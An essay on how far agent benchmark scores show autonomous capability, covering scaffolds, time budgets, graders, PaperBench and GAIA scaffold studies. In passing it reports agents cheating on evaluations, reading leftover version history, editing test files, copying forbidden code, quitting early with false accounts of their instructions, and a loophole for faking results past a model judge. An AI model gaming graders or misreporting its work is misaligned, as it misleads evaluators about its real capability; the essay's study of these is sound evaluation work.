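# Agent benchmark scores as evidence of autonomous capability: scaffolds, time budgets and graders

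## What an agent benchmark score is and what it is used to show

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Each task gives the system tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. A grading procedure then checks the result, and the benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks the system completed. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers and officials cite them as evidence of how much work a model can do on its own. That inference depends on several assumptions, which are easiest to see by following one task through the procedure.

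### One task, from fault report to percentage

A benchmark might contain 100 programming tasks, one of which is to fix a fault in a public library's loan software. When a borrower renews a one-month loan on 31 January, the program tries to set a due date of 31 February and crashes. The *task* consists of a written report of this fault, a copy of the software's code on an isolated computer, and a criterion for success, which is that renewals must work on every day of the year and everything that worked before must still work.

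The *model* is the language model under test. It takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The *scaffold*, often called a harness, is the software around the model that lets it act. It sends the model the fault report, general instructions and a list of tools. If the model replies with a request to open the renewal code, the scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the model's next input. The loop repeats with edits, commands and error messages. The scaffold also determines what to drop when the text grows too long for the model, whether to retry a failed command, and when to stop. The model and scaffold together form the *agent*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company behind the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent always tests the two together.

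Each attempt has a *budget*, a limit in hours, turns, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In this example, the limit is two hours. After 35 minutes, the agent has changed the code so that a renewal on 31 January falls due on 28 February, has run the program once, and reports that the fault is fixed. The attempt's *trajectory* is the complete record of its model outputs, tool calls and results.

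The agent's announcement does not affect its score. A *grader* is any procedure that turns an agent's output into a score, and this benchmark has a *programmatic grader*, which runs code. It runs twelve tests that the agent never saw. Three failed on the original program and should now pass, while the other nine already passed and should still do so. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark built from bug reports on real Python projects, is graded on the same principle, as Anthropic explains. The agent in the example did not account for leap years, so one test fails and the attempt scores zero.

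Tests like these suit software. For a research report or a legal memo, benchmark designers often use a *model judge*, a language model that grades the work against a *rubric*, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights. They check the judge by comparing its verdicts with *expert labels*, the verdicts of qualified people on the same work.

Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, careful evaluators make several attempts at each task. If three of five attempts at the library task succeed, its success rate is 0.6. The benchmark score is the mean of the success rates for all 100 tasks, say 46%. An agent that always solves 46 of the tasks and never solves the other 54 would get that score, and so would an agent that solves each task 46% of the time. Other ways of summarizing the same attempts give very different numbers. Anthropic describes pass@k, the probability that at least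 one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and the success rate is 0.6, pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, while pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

### Who wants the evidence

*Autonomous capability* is the ability to complete long tasks without human help. A task's length usually means the time a skilled person would need, since an agent may finish the same work in minutes.

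Developers measure autonomous capability to learn whether a new model will work better in their products and how much AI research their models could take over. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from the independent evaluator METR, describes the ability to automate AI research as a key capability for developers to monitor, because in some economic models automated research could compress many years of progress into months. METR itself worries most about loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people can no longer correct. Its *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November, lists two related aims, which are to find better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control and to better understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world ability.

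Governments test AI systems for security and to guide purchasing. A presentation by the US standards agency, NIST (2026), lists evaluations of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, alongside tests for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also mentions decisions about which AI systems to buy and how to introduce them.

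Outsiders often cannot inspect other kinds of evidence about a model's capability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. With a public benchmark, anyone with access to the model can at least rerun the tasks.

### Validity belongs to a reading of the score

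*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. This definition follows the testing theorist Michael Kane, who held in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that validity is a property of a proposed interpretation or use, so a test by itself is neither valid nor invalid.

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) illustrates the idea with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test has high *reliability*, meaning that repeating it under equivalent conditions would give much the same result, and its results correlate strongly with the disease. Yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because PSA levels are often high in men without cancer and the false alarms lead to needless biopsies. The test is still useful for monitoring a cancer after diagnosis and treatment.

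People make the same mistake with benchmark scores. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman for NIST's AI testing centre, observes that people often claim to have measured mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering maths problems. In the library example, a score of 46% might be good evidence that this agent repairs about half of such faults in similar code, but poor evidence that the model could maintain the library's software for a year.

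### The chain from output to real work

Kane's remedy is to write out every inference between the observed performance and the final claim and look for evidence on each, starting with the most doubtful. He usually lists four. As Cook and Hatala explain them, *scoring* turns a performance into a score, *generalization* treats that score as typical of the whole range of test tasks, *extrapolation* applies it to real life, and the last inference bases a decision on it. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) point out in *The interpretation-use argument* that Kane offered the four as examples, not as a checklist. Researchers who study language exams have added an *explanation* inference before extrapolation, which is that the ability of interest accounts for the results. Agent benchmarks need the same addition because a model and a scaffold produce the score together, while the claim is usually about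 the model alone.

With that addition, someone who cites the 46% as evidence of what the model can do at work is assuming four things:

1. The grader judged the outputs correctly.
2. The result would recur on similar tasks and in fresh runs.
3. The result reflects the model, and not only this setup.
4. The result carries over to real work.

Correct grading requires that the twelve tests pass when renewals work and fail when they do not. An agent could write a special rule for 31 January and leave 31 March broken, and if no test tries 31 March, the grader will record a success. (Researchers call this a failure of outcome validity, as opposed to task validity, which concerns whether the task demands the right ability in the first place.)

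Whether a score would recur depends partly on statistics. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), which adapts Kane's approach to machine learning, gives three conditions that are together sufficient: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. A score of 46% on 100 such tasks has a standard error of up to five percentage points (√(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.05), so a rival's 50% is weak evidence that the rival is better. The first condition fails if the repaired library code was on the web when the developer trained the model, because the model may have memorized the repair.

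In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe an identification problem with attributing the result to the model. In one of their examples, a model requests a tool but includes a stray comma. A strict scaffold rejects the request as a failed call, while a permissive one repairs it and continues. The same model output can therefore lead to failure under the first scaffold and success under the second.

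Extrapolating to real work is usually the hardest step to support. A real librarian might report the fault in one vague sentence, the code might have no tests, and a colleague might reject a working repair because nobody else could read it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) opens with the statement that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear despite rapid progress on benchmarks.

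Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's image of a bridge, in which one failed span can bring down the conclusion even if the others hold. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services from benchmark scores, is an example. Its audit of Kane's inferences found that six of the nine benchmarks it could test worked differently for models from different release years, so the scoring inference failed. Generalization was not established. Extrapolation passed because estimated capability rose with release date across 757 models (a rank correlation of 0.88) and tracked two outside criteria. The correlation with release date is weak evidence, since many things about AI models have risen over time, and passing extrapolation does not repair the failure in scoring.

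### Four readings of one number

How much of the chain a reader needs depends on the claim. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain that people read one score as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress and a property of a deployed agent. They consider only the last well defined. That is a little too strong, because holding the scaffold fixed, as they propose, also gives a well-defined comparison of models, though only under that scaffold. For claims about autonomous work, it helps to separate four readings.

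A benchmark score can be used to show how well a particular system does. A library that plans to install exactly this agent doesn't need to know how much of the score is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. It does need the grading to be correct, the result to recur, and some reason to think that its own faults resemble those in the benchmark. If users will get only one attempt, pass@5 is the wrong figure for them, because it counts a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds.

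The ranking of models on a benchmark can hold even when their absolute scores are unreliable. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, with new pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Agent rankings may not be as stable, because agents, unlike image classifiers, run in a scaffold, which can suit one model better than another. Zhu and colleagues therefore distinguish the question of which model contributes more under a fixed scaffold from the question of which agent product performs best.

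Safety evaluators often want to know the most a model can do, because a user with more patience may get more out of it than the test did. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show the ability it has, through scaffold, prompts, budget or training. It conflicts with fair comparison between models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to grade all models identically but to let prompts and settings vary when the aim is each model's best performance. It also warns against tuning on the tasks that produce the final score. If someone adjusts the scaffold until the library task succeeds, the reported score will overstate how well the model does on new tasks.

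**How fast ability is growing.** The usual measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A constant bias doesn't affect the estimated growth rate. If every measurement is half the true horizon, the doubling time is still right, because the factor cancels when one horizon is divided by another. A changing bias does distort the estimate, for instance when evaluators get better at elicitation from year to year, or when models approach the top of the benchmark. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the 2019–2025 pace she cites. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and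 colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Which way the errors push

Faults in a benchmark tend to push the score in predictable directions. The table shows what each fault would look like in the library task when the score is used as evidence of the model's ability.

| Fault | In the library task | Effect on the score |
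|---|---|---|
| Weak scaffold | The scaffold cuts off the error message that names the faulty line | Usually understates ability |
| Short budget | Time runs out before the agent checks leap years | Usually understates ability |
| Lenient grader | The tests try only 31 January | Overstates ability |
| Exploited grader | The agent finds the test files and edits them | Overstates ability |
| Over-strict grader | A test insists on 28 February although the report would allow 1 March | Understates ability |

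All of this happens in practice. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left over from earlier attempts. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that looked for reasons the model's score might be too low or too high. An AI review of the model's reasoning suggested that it was probably not underperforming on purpose, but found many cases of cheating. Anthropic also reports that several tasks in METR's time-horizon suite told agents to reach a certain score, but the over-strict grader required them to exceed it, so models that ignored the stated goal did better than models that followed it.

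Changes to the grader and scaffold can greatly affect an agent's score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the computations in published papers. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults corrected and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because the grader and scaffold changed together, the two scores do not show how much each contributed to the gain.

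Opposite grading errors can also cancel out. If the grader wrongly passes eight of the library benchmark's attempts and wrongly fails eight others, the score is still the correct 46%. Reading the trajectories would reveal the mistakes, which is why Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of them.

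## PaperBench: one benchmark with its scaffold, hours and judge examined

The CORE-Bench example did not separate the effects of the scaffold and the grader. PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025, makes each part easier to examine. Its developers ran the same models in two scaffolds, let one agent work for 36 hours, and compared their model judge with expert labels. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) proposes the benchmark as a measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The scores are out of date because the models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, but the experiments are still among the most useful for seeing what affects a benchmark score.

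### From a paper to a percentage

The agent receives a machine-learning paper and must write all the code to repeat its experiments. It may browse the web but not look at the authors' own code. CORE-Bench, by contrast, gives the agent the original code. All 20 papers were Spotlight or Oral presentations at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The developers left out papers that needed several linked computers, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They approached 42 authors, of whom 20 agreed to help. The benchmark therefore covers well-regarded papers that can be reproduced on one computer, which is a narrower range than machine-learning research as a whole.

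For each paper, two engineers drafted a rubric and one of the paper's authors corrected it, a job that took many tens of hours. The agent never sees the rubric. It submits a folder of code with a script that should run every experiment. The evaluators copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script there, so a results file left over from the agent's session earns no credit.

The rubrics contain 8,316 pass/fail criteria of three types. A *Code Development* criterion is met if the code appears to implement something correctly, an *Execution* criterion if the clean run carried out a particular step, and a *Result Match* criterion if the run's output agrees with a finding in the paper. Replication means matching the results, and PaperBench includes the other two types to give partial credit.

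The criteria sit at the ends of a tree, and each branch has a weight relative to its neighbours. Suppose a paper introduces a way to shrink a language model and claims that it beats an older method. A very small rubric might look like this:

| Branch | Criterion | Weight within branch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method (weight 3) | The code implements it (Code Development) | 2 | Pass |
| | The script shrinks the model and records its accuracy (Execution) | 1 | Pass |
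| | Accuracy stays as high as the paper reports (Result Match) | 1 | Fail |
| Comparison (weight 1) | The code implements the older method (Code Development) | 1 | Pass |
| | The new method beats the older one (Result Match) | 1 | Fail |

The first branch scores (2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75 and the second scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The whole submission scores (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5) / 4, or about 69%, although it reproduced neither of the paper's findings. If the script had crashed on the fresh machine, the code alone would still have earned 50%.

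Real submissions likewise earned most of their points for Code Development. The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0% overall, with 35.4% on Code Development, 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match. It therefore replicated far less than a fifth of the research. The rubric weights also involve judgement, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be equally valid.

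### Two scaffolds and two rankings

The main experiment used a simple scaffold called BasicAgent, which lets a model run commands and Python code, browse the web and page through long files. It drops old messages when the conversation gets too long. The model can stop at any time by calling an "end task" tool. Each model had three attempts at each paper, with up to 12 hours per attempt. Claude led with 21.0%, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less.

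The gap may be partly due to models quitting early. In the logs, every model except Claude often did so, claiming that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Models that quit usually said they had been told to do only a partial replication. The instructions did warn that the agent might not have time for everything, but they also told it to keep working until it had reproduced all the core contributions.

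The developers therefore built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent. It has no "end task" tool, so the agent has to work for the full time, and it prompts the model for only the next step at each turn. The table gives scores in percent. The last two rows show the longer run and the human attempts, which are discussed later, and the human row covers only three papers.

| Agent or group | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
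|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 8.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
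| Best human attempts | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The new scaffold helped both OpenAI models and hurt Claude, so the ranking of o1 and Claude reversed. The reversal holds across most of the papers. Claude is ahead of o1 on 15 of the 20 papers with BasicAgent, while o1 is ahead on 16 with IterativeAgent. The gain for o3-mini is less solid, because more than a third of it came from a single paper, on which its three attempts scored 68%, 54% and 14%.

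With IterativeAgent, o1 wrote much more of the required code, and its Code Development score more than doubled. But its Execution score did not rise and its Result Match score stayed at zero, so it came no closer to reproducing the papers' findings.

The experiment does not show which feature of IterativeAgent mattered, because the developers removed the option to end early and rewrote the prompts at the same time. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts happen to suit OpenAI's reasoning models. They also suspect that Claude would overtake o1's IterativeAgent score if the only change to BasicAgent were to stop it from ending early. If they are right, the reversal is better evidence about prompt design than about either model. They regard all of these scores as a first baseline, not as the upper limit of what the models could do.

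The 24.4% for o1 has a published standard error of 0.7 points, which measures how much the average would move if someone repeated the runs on the same papers. For a different set of 20 papers, the standard error is about 2.4 points, because o1's scores on individual papers have a standard deviation of about 11 points (11 / √20 ≈ 2.4). In judging whether a score would recur on other research, I would count the sample as much closer to 20 than to 8,000. Starace and colleagues argue that counting only papers understates the benchmark's size, because each paper brings hundreds of criteria. But criteria within a paper tend to be met or missed together, and one paper supplies 1,963 of the 8,316.

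### Thirty-six hours of o1 and 48 hours of people

With BasicAgent, the 12-hour limit often didn't matter because the models stopped long before it. IterativeAgent made it possible to measure the effect of more time. The developers ran o1 for 36 hours and graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. The final score was 26.0%, 1.6 points above the 12-hour result, and most of the progress had come in the first hour.

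The total stayed flat, although what the agent achieved changed slightly. Compared with the 12-hour runs, Code Development stayed about the same, Execution rose from 4.5% to 7.4%, and Result Match rose from zero to 1.4%. The Execution difference is not much larger than the error in the two estimates. Still, o1 may have spent some of the extra day getting its code to run, which these rubrics reward less than writing it. The plateau is also a result for o1 in this scaffold, and the model might have used the hours better in one that made it test its own script.

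For comparison, the developers recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning, and screened them with a CV review and a technical test. They collected three independent attempts at each of four papers, matching participants to the papers they felt most confident about replicating. Participants worked part-time over four weeks, with instructions and a graphics processor similar to the agents'. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the baseline is for experts with access to the AI tools of the time.

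After one week, the developers graded all the attempts and let only the best of the three on each paper continue. Participants recorded their hours on a timesheet, including time when their machines ran experiments unattended, and the developers graded snapshots of the work at various points. One of the four remaining attempts ended at 24 hours, leaving three papers for the longer comparison. On these, the human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

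o1 was ahead at first, while the people were presumably still reading, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. RE-Bench, an earlier comparison of agents and experts on research engineering, had found a similar pattern.

The human figure is the best of three attempts, chosen after a week, while o1's is an average over three repeats, so the comparison favours the humans. We can roughly estimate the advantage from o1's own results. Taking its best 12-hour attempt on each of the 20 papers, instead of the average, would raise its score from 24.4% to 29.8%. An advantage of five or six points would not close a gap of nearly 15, though human attempts may vary more than o1's did. The comparison with humans also covers only three papers. I think the result supports the claim that a well-matched expert could get further than o1 in two full days of recorded work, but it is weak evidence of how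 much further.

Even the experts' selected attempts met only 8.9% of the Result Match criteria by weight. A low PaperBench score therefore does not show that an agent does worse than a skilled person would in a week or two. Interpreting the score fairly requires comparing it with the experts' scores.

### What the test of the judge establishes

Grading one submission by hand took an expert tens of hours in early trials, so the developers built a model judge called SimpleJudge, which grades one criterion at a time. For each criterion, the model receives the paper, the authors' clarifications, some neighbouring criteria and the relevant files from the submission. If the files are too long to fit in its context window, the model ranks them by relevance and receives at most ten. It describes what a correct solution would look like, compares this with the files, and gives a verdict of 0 or 1.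 Grading a submission costs about $66 with o3-mini as the judge model, compared with the developers' estimate of about $1,200 for an expert.

To test the judge, PaperBench introduced JudgeEval, a set of partial replications of five papers, with each replication graded by hand against the full rubric. It scored each judge model by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines how often the judge's passes were right with how many of the true passes it found. o3-mini scored 0.83, while random verdicts scored 0.49. The larger o1 scored only slightly higher, at 0.84, and cost $830 per paper. PaperBench concluded that SimpleJudge with o3-mini is a reasonable stand-in for a human judge.

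That conclusion holds better for some criteria than for others. The judge's F1 score was 0.94 for Result Match, 0.82 for Execution and 0.72 for Code Development. Its accuracy mattered most on Code Development, where agents earned nearly all their points. The low score there makes sense, because it is hard for anyone to tell whether code is correct without running it.

The graded replications may also differ from what agents submit. Starace and colleagues say the replications were made either from scratch or by modifying the original authors' code. Code adapted from a finished research project probably looks quite different from an agent's unfinished attempt.

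The benchmark's results suggest that the judge's error rate does depend on the submission. As the judge, o3-mini got about 17% of its verdicts wrong on JudgeEval. If it had wrongly passed 17% of the unmet criteria in every submission, no agent could have scored much below 17%. Yet o3-mini's submissions as an agent with BasicAgent scored 2.6% overall and 5.1% on Code Development. The judge was evidently good at failing submissions that contained very little. A long, plausible program with a subtle mistake is harder to judge. With IterativeAgent, o1 may have produced many of these, since it scored 43% for writing code and under 5% for running it. JudgeEval does not report accuracy separately for that kind of submission.

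The human labels are another weak point. Starace and colleagues treat them as the truth and report no measure of agreement between human graders. Their chart of cost and accuracy gives the human expert a perfect score by assumption. If two experts would agree on nearly every criterion, then 0.83 leaves plenty of room for improvement. If they would often disagree about whether code "implements" a method, the judge may already be close to the best that anyone could measure with one set of labels. (Later sections explain how to test for this.)

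Finally, JudgeEval mostly checks individual verdicts, while PaperBench reports a weighted total. In the small rubric above, a wrong verdict would move the score by 37.5 points on the first criterion and by about 19 on the second. A few errors on heavy criteria can distort the total even when most verdicts are right. In an experiment on cheaper grading, the developers compared the judge's overall score with a human's for one submission, but one comparison is too few to estimate the error in an agent's average.

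The result depends partly on the choice of judge, though this doesn't show that the 2025 ranking was wrong. *RECLAIM* (2026), a newer benchmark for reproducing machine-learning papers, cites a related example from work on AI-Researcher, a system that writes research papers. The share of its papers that a model judge considered comparable to the human original ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on which model did the judging. Those judges reviewed manuscripts without checking the results, a much looser task than SimpleJudge's, so PaperBench scores are unlikely to vary that much.

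### Copied code and copied results

An agent could also score well by copying. The developers listed forbidden websites for each paper, including the authors' code, and searched the agents' logs for those addresses. After manual review of each hit, they found 10 violations in 646 runs and set those scores to zero. The paper-by-paper results show that six came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, three from DeepSeek-R1 and one from GPT-4o, so the disqualifications did not affect the comparison between o1 and Claude. The search would miss code copied from an unlisted site or memorized in training. Starace and colleagues thought memorization was unlikely in the models of the time, because the papers were so recent, but that it might inflate later models' scores.

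The clean re-run also has a gap. The paper gives the agent the numbers it is supposed to reproduce, so it could write a program that prints them into a new results file, which would appear during the re-run like any genuine result. SimpleJudge might not detect this, because when it grades a Result Match criterion it is given the script, the log and the output files but not the rest of the source code. This could hardly have mattered in 2025, when Result Match scores were close to zero, but it would matter for a model that scored well on them. The developers say they cannot rule out loopholes, and recommend testing judges with submissions designed to fool them.

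### The code-only variant

A full evaluation of o1 with IterativeAgent cost about $8,000 for one attempt at each paper, before grading. PaperBench therefore has a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the re-run and grades only the Code Development criteria. This lowers the grading cost to about $10 per paper, and agents no longer need a graphics processor. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

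Code-Dev scores are only weakly related to scores on the full benchmark. For o1, the correlation between them was 0.48, so differences in the Code-Dev score account for about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in the full score. This suggests that the papers on which o1 wrote the most acceptable code were often not the ones on which it did best overall. Because the figure covers only one model, it does not show whether Code-Dev would rank different models in the same order as the full benchmark.

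Code-Dev is cheap, which has attracted people building new scaffolds. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a five-paper subset and took the best of three attempts. With o3-mini, BasicAgent scored 17.9%, IterativeAgent scored 24.6%, and PaperCoder, an agent designed to turn papers into code, scored 42.3%. Adding a library of tested code from related papers raised PaperCoder's score to 53.2%. DeepSeek-R1 with PaperCoder and the library scored highest, at 60.3%.

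The scaffold made a large difference, although the time allowed may also have contributed, since the one-hour limit applied to BasicAgent and IterativeAgent. The 60.3% is not comparable with Claude's 21.0% on the full benchmark because it covers a quarter of the papers, counts only the best of three attempts, and includes credit for code that nobody had to run.

### Later results

OpenAI used a modified version of PaperBench in later system cards. For GPT-5, in August 2025, it turned off web browsing and used only the 10 of the 20 papers that each need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. GPT-5 had the highest score of any OpenAI model up to that point. OpenAI then reported new highs for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and GPT-5.2-Codex in December. It plots the scores in the cards without stating them in the text, and does not describe the scaffold or the time limit in the PaperBench entries.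 Because these tests used half the papers and no browsing, their scores cannot be compared directly with earlier ones, such as o1's 13.2%.

In the December card, OpenAI cited PaperBench and three other tests as grounds for ruling out that GPT-5.2-Codex matched a capable mid-career research engineer. An agent benchmark can support such a conclusion only if the scaffold and budget gave the model a fair chance. The reversal between o1 and Claude shows how easily they may not.

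OpenAI left PaperBench out of the equivalent tests when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and gave no reason for the change. It also left PaperBench out of the revised set in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). There, OpenAI wrote that it wanted more realistic, end-to-end tasks. It added that models were approaching the top score on one existing test and that another contained problems that could not be solved, but neither test was PaperBench.

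The design was still being used after OpenAI stopped using it in those cards. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) applies the clean re-run and the hidden rubric to other sciences. An agent must submit everything needed to repeat a study, including any simulations and analysis, in the software environment that the field uses.

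## How the scaffold changes the score

o1 and Claude ranked in opposite order under PaperBench's two scaffolds, but the scaffolds differed in several ways, so the reversal cannot be traced to any one feature. Other studies have examined individual parts of the scaffold, or changed it while keeping the model and tasks fixed.

### What each part can do

The scaffold in the library example had instructions, tools, retries and a stopping rule. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds by cost and accuracy, write that a scaffold may also include a memory, calls to other models, and steps that criticize an answer or choose among several. Each of these parts can help an attempt succeed or cause it to fail.

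Tools can help a model do things it otherwise couldn't, such as look something up on the web, but they also give it more ways to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite an agent at the software company Vercel whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% after developers cut its tools from 15 to 2. Tools also affect how a model approaches a task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 read results off a picture of a chart in 56% of its runs in one scaffold and 1% in another. Across the models they compared, chart reading worked 93% of the time when the original program had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the program had not and the model used the chart as a fallback.

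Context handling, which determines what text the model sees at each step, matters most in long tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to learn the rules by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh at each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, in which a summary takes the place of old messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change.

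A planning step can stop an agent from acting on its first idea too quickly, but it can also commit the agent to a plan made before it has looked at anything. In an experiment described below, the same planning scaffold raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 69% to 86% on one set of questions and cut Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 46% to 23% on an easier set.

Retries let an agent recover from a crashed command or a mistyped request. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agents that corrected such an error during a run were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed. Some of that difference may arise because errors are easier to correct on easier tasks. Retries also use up time. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failed runs, and in 14 of them the agent had run out of time while making one unsuccessful repair after another.

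Some scaffolds ask the model several times and submit the most common answer. If three independent answers to a yes-or-no question each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time, so voting lowers the score of a model that is usually wrong. A scaffold can also lower the score by changing the form of the final answer. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents are supposed to return a blank if they can't find an answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that their scaffold's instructions conflicted with this, which led some models to submit an explanation of why they were abstaining. The grader marked these explanations as wrong answers.

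A scaffold's stopping rule can end an attempt too early or let it go on too long. On PaperBench, models quit with hours left. On one task in Nadgir and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 computed the correct value but reached the 45-minute limit before the scaffold collected its answer.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace (2026) tested the combined effect of such choices. (He is not the Starace who led the PaperBench study.) GAIA's questions for a general assistant require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and a program checks each short answer. Starace registered his predictions in advance and ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. Of these, 53 came from Level 1, the easiest of GAIA's three levels, and 86 from Level 2.

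The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In planner-actor-rater, the model writes a short plan as the planner, carries it out as the actor, and then, as the rater, either accepts the answer or sends it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without using any tools, then follows it from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. It leaves out 314 attempts that ended because of a fault involving Anthropic's programming interface.

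| Model and level | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Level 1 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Level 1 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Level 1 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Level 1 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.5, Level 1 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Level 2 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Level 2 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
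| Claude Opus 4.7, Level 2 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Level 2 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Level 2 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models fit this prediction on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. There was no such decline on Level 2, where the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the largest overall. A statistical test confirmed that the effect of the scaffold differed between models. Starace concluded that the scaffold's effect will not necessarily disappear as models improve.

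He had also expected planner-then-executor to do especially well on questions with an attached document. It did not, but only 16 questions had one, and some models already answered nearly all of them correctly while others answered very few.

The study's main weakness is that ReAct had different tools. It used a browser that moves from page to page, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, so most of the 28-point gap for Opus could come from the tools. Starace regards the comparison between the two planning scaffolds, which shared a set of tools, as the clean one. Their Level 2 scores differ by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Sensitivity to the scaffold does fall in this comparison as the Claude models get stronger, but Gemini's 11-point difference shows that a strong model can still be sensitive. The study is good evidence that a whole scaffold,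 tools included, can greatly change a strong model's score, but much weaker evidence that the arrangement of planning and acting does so.

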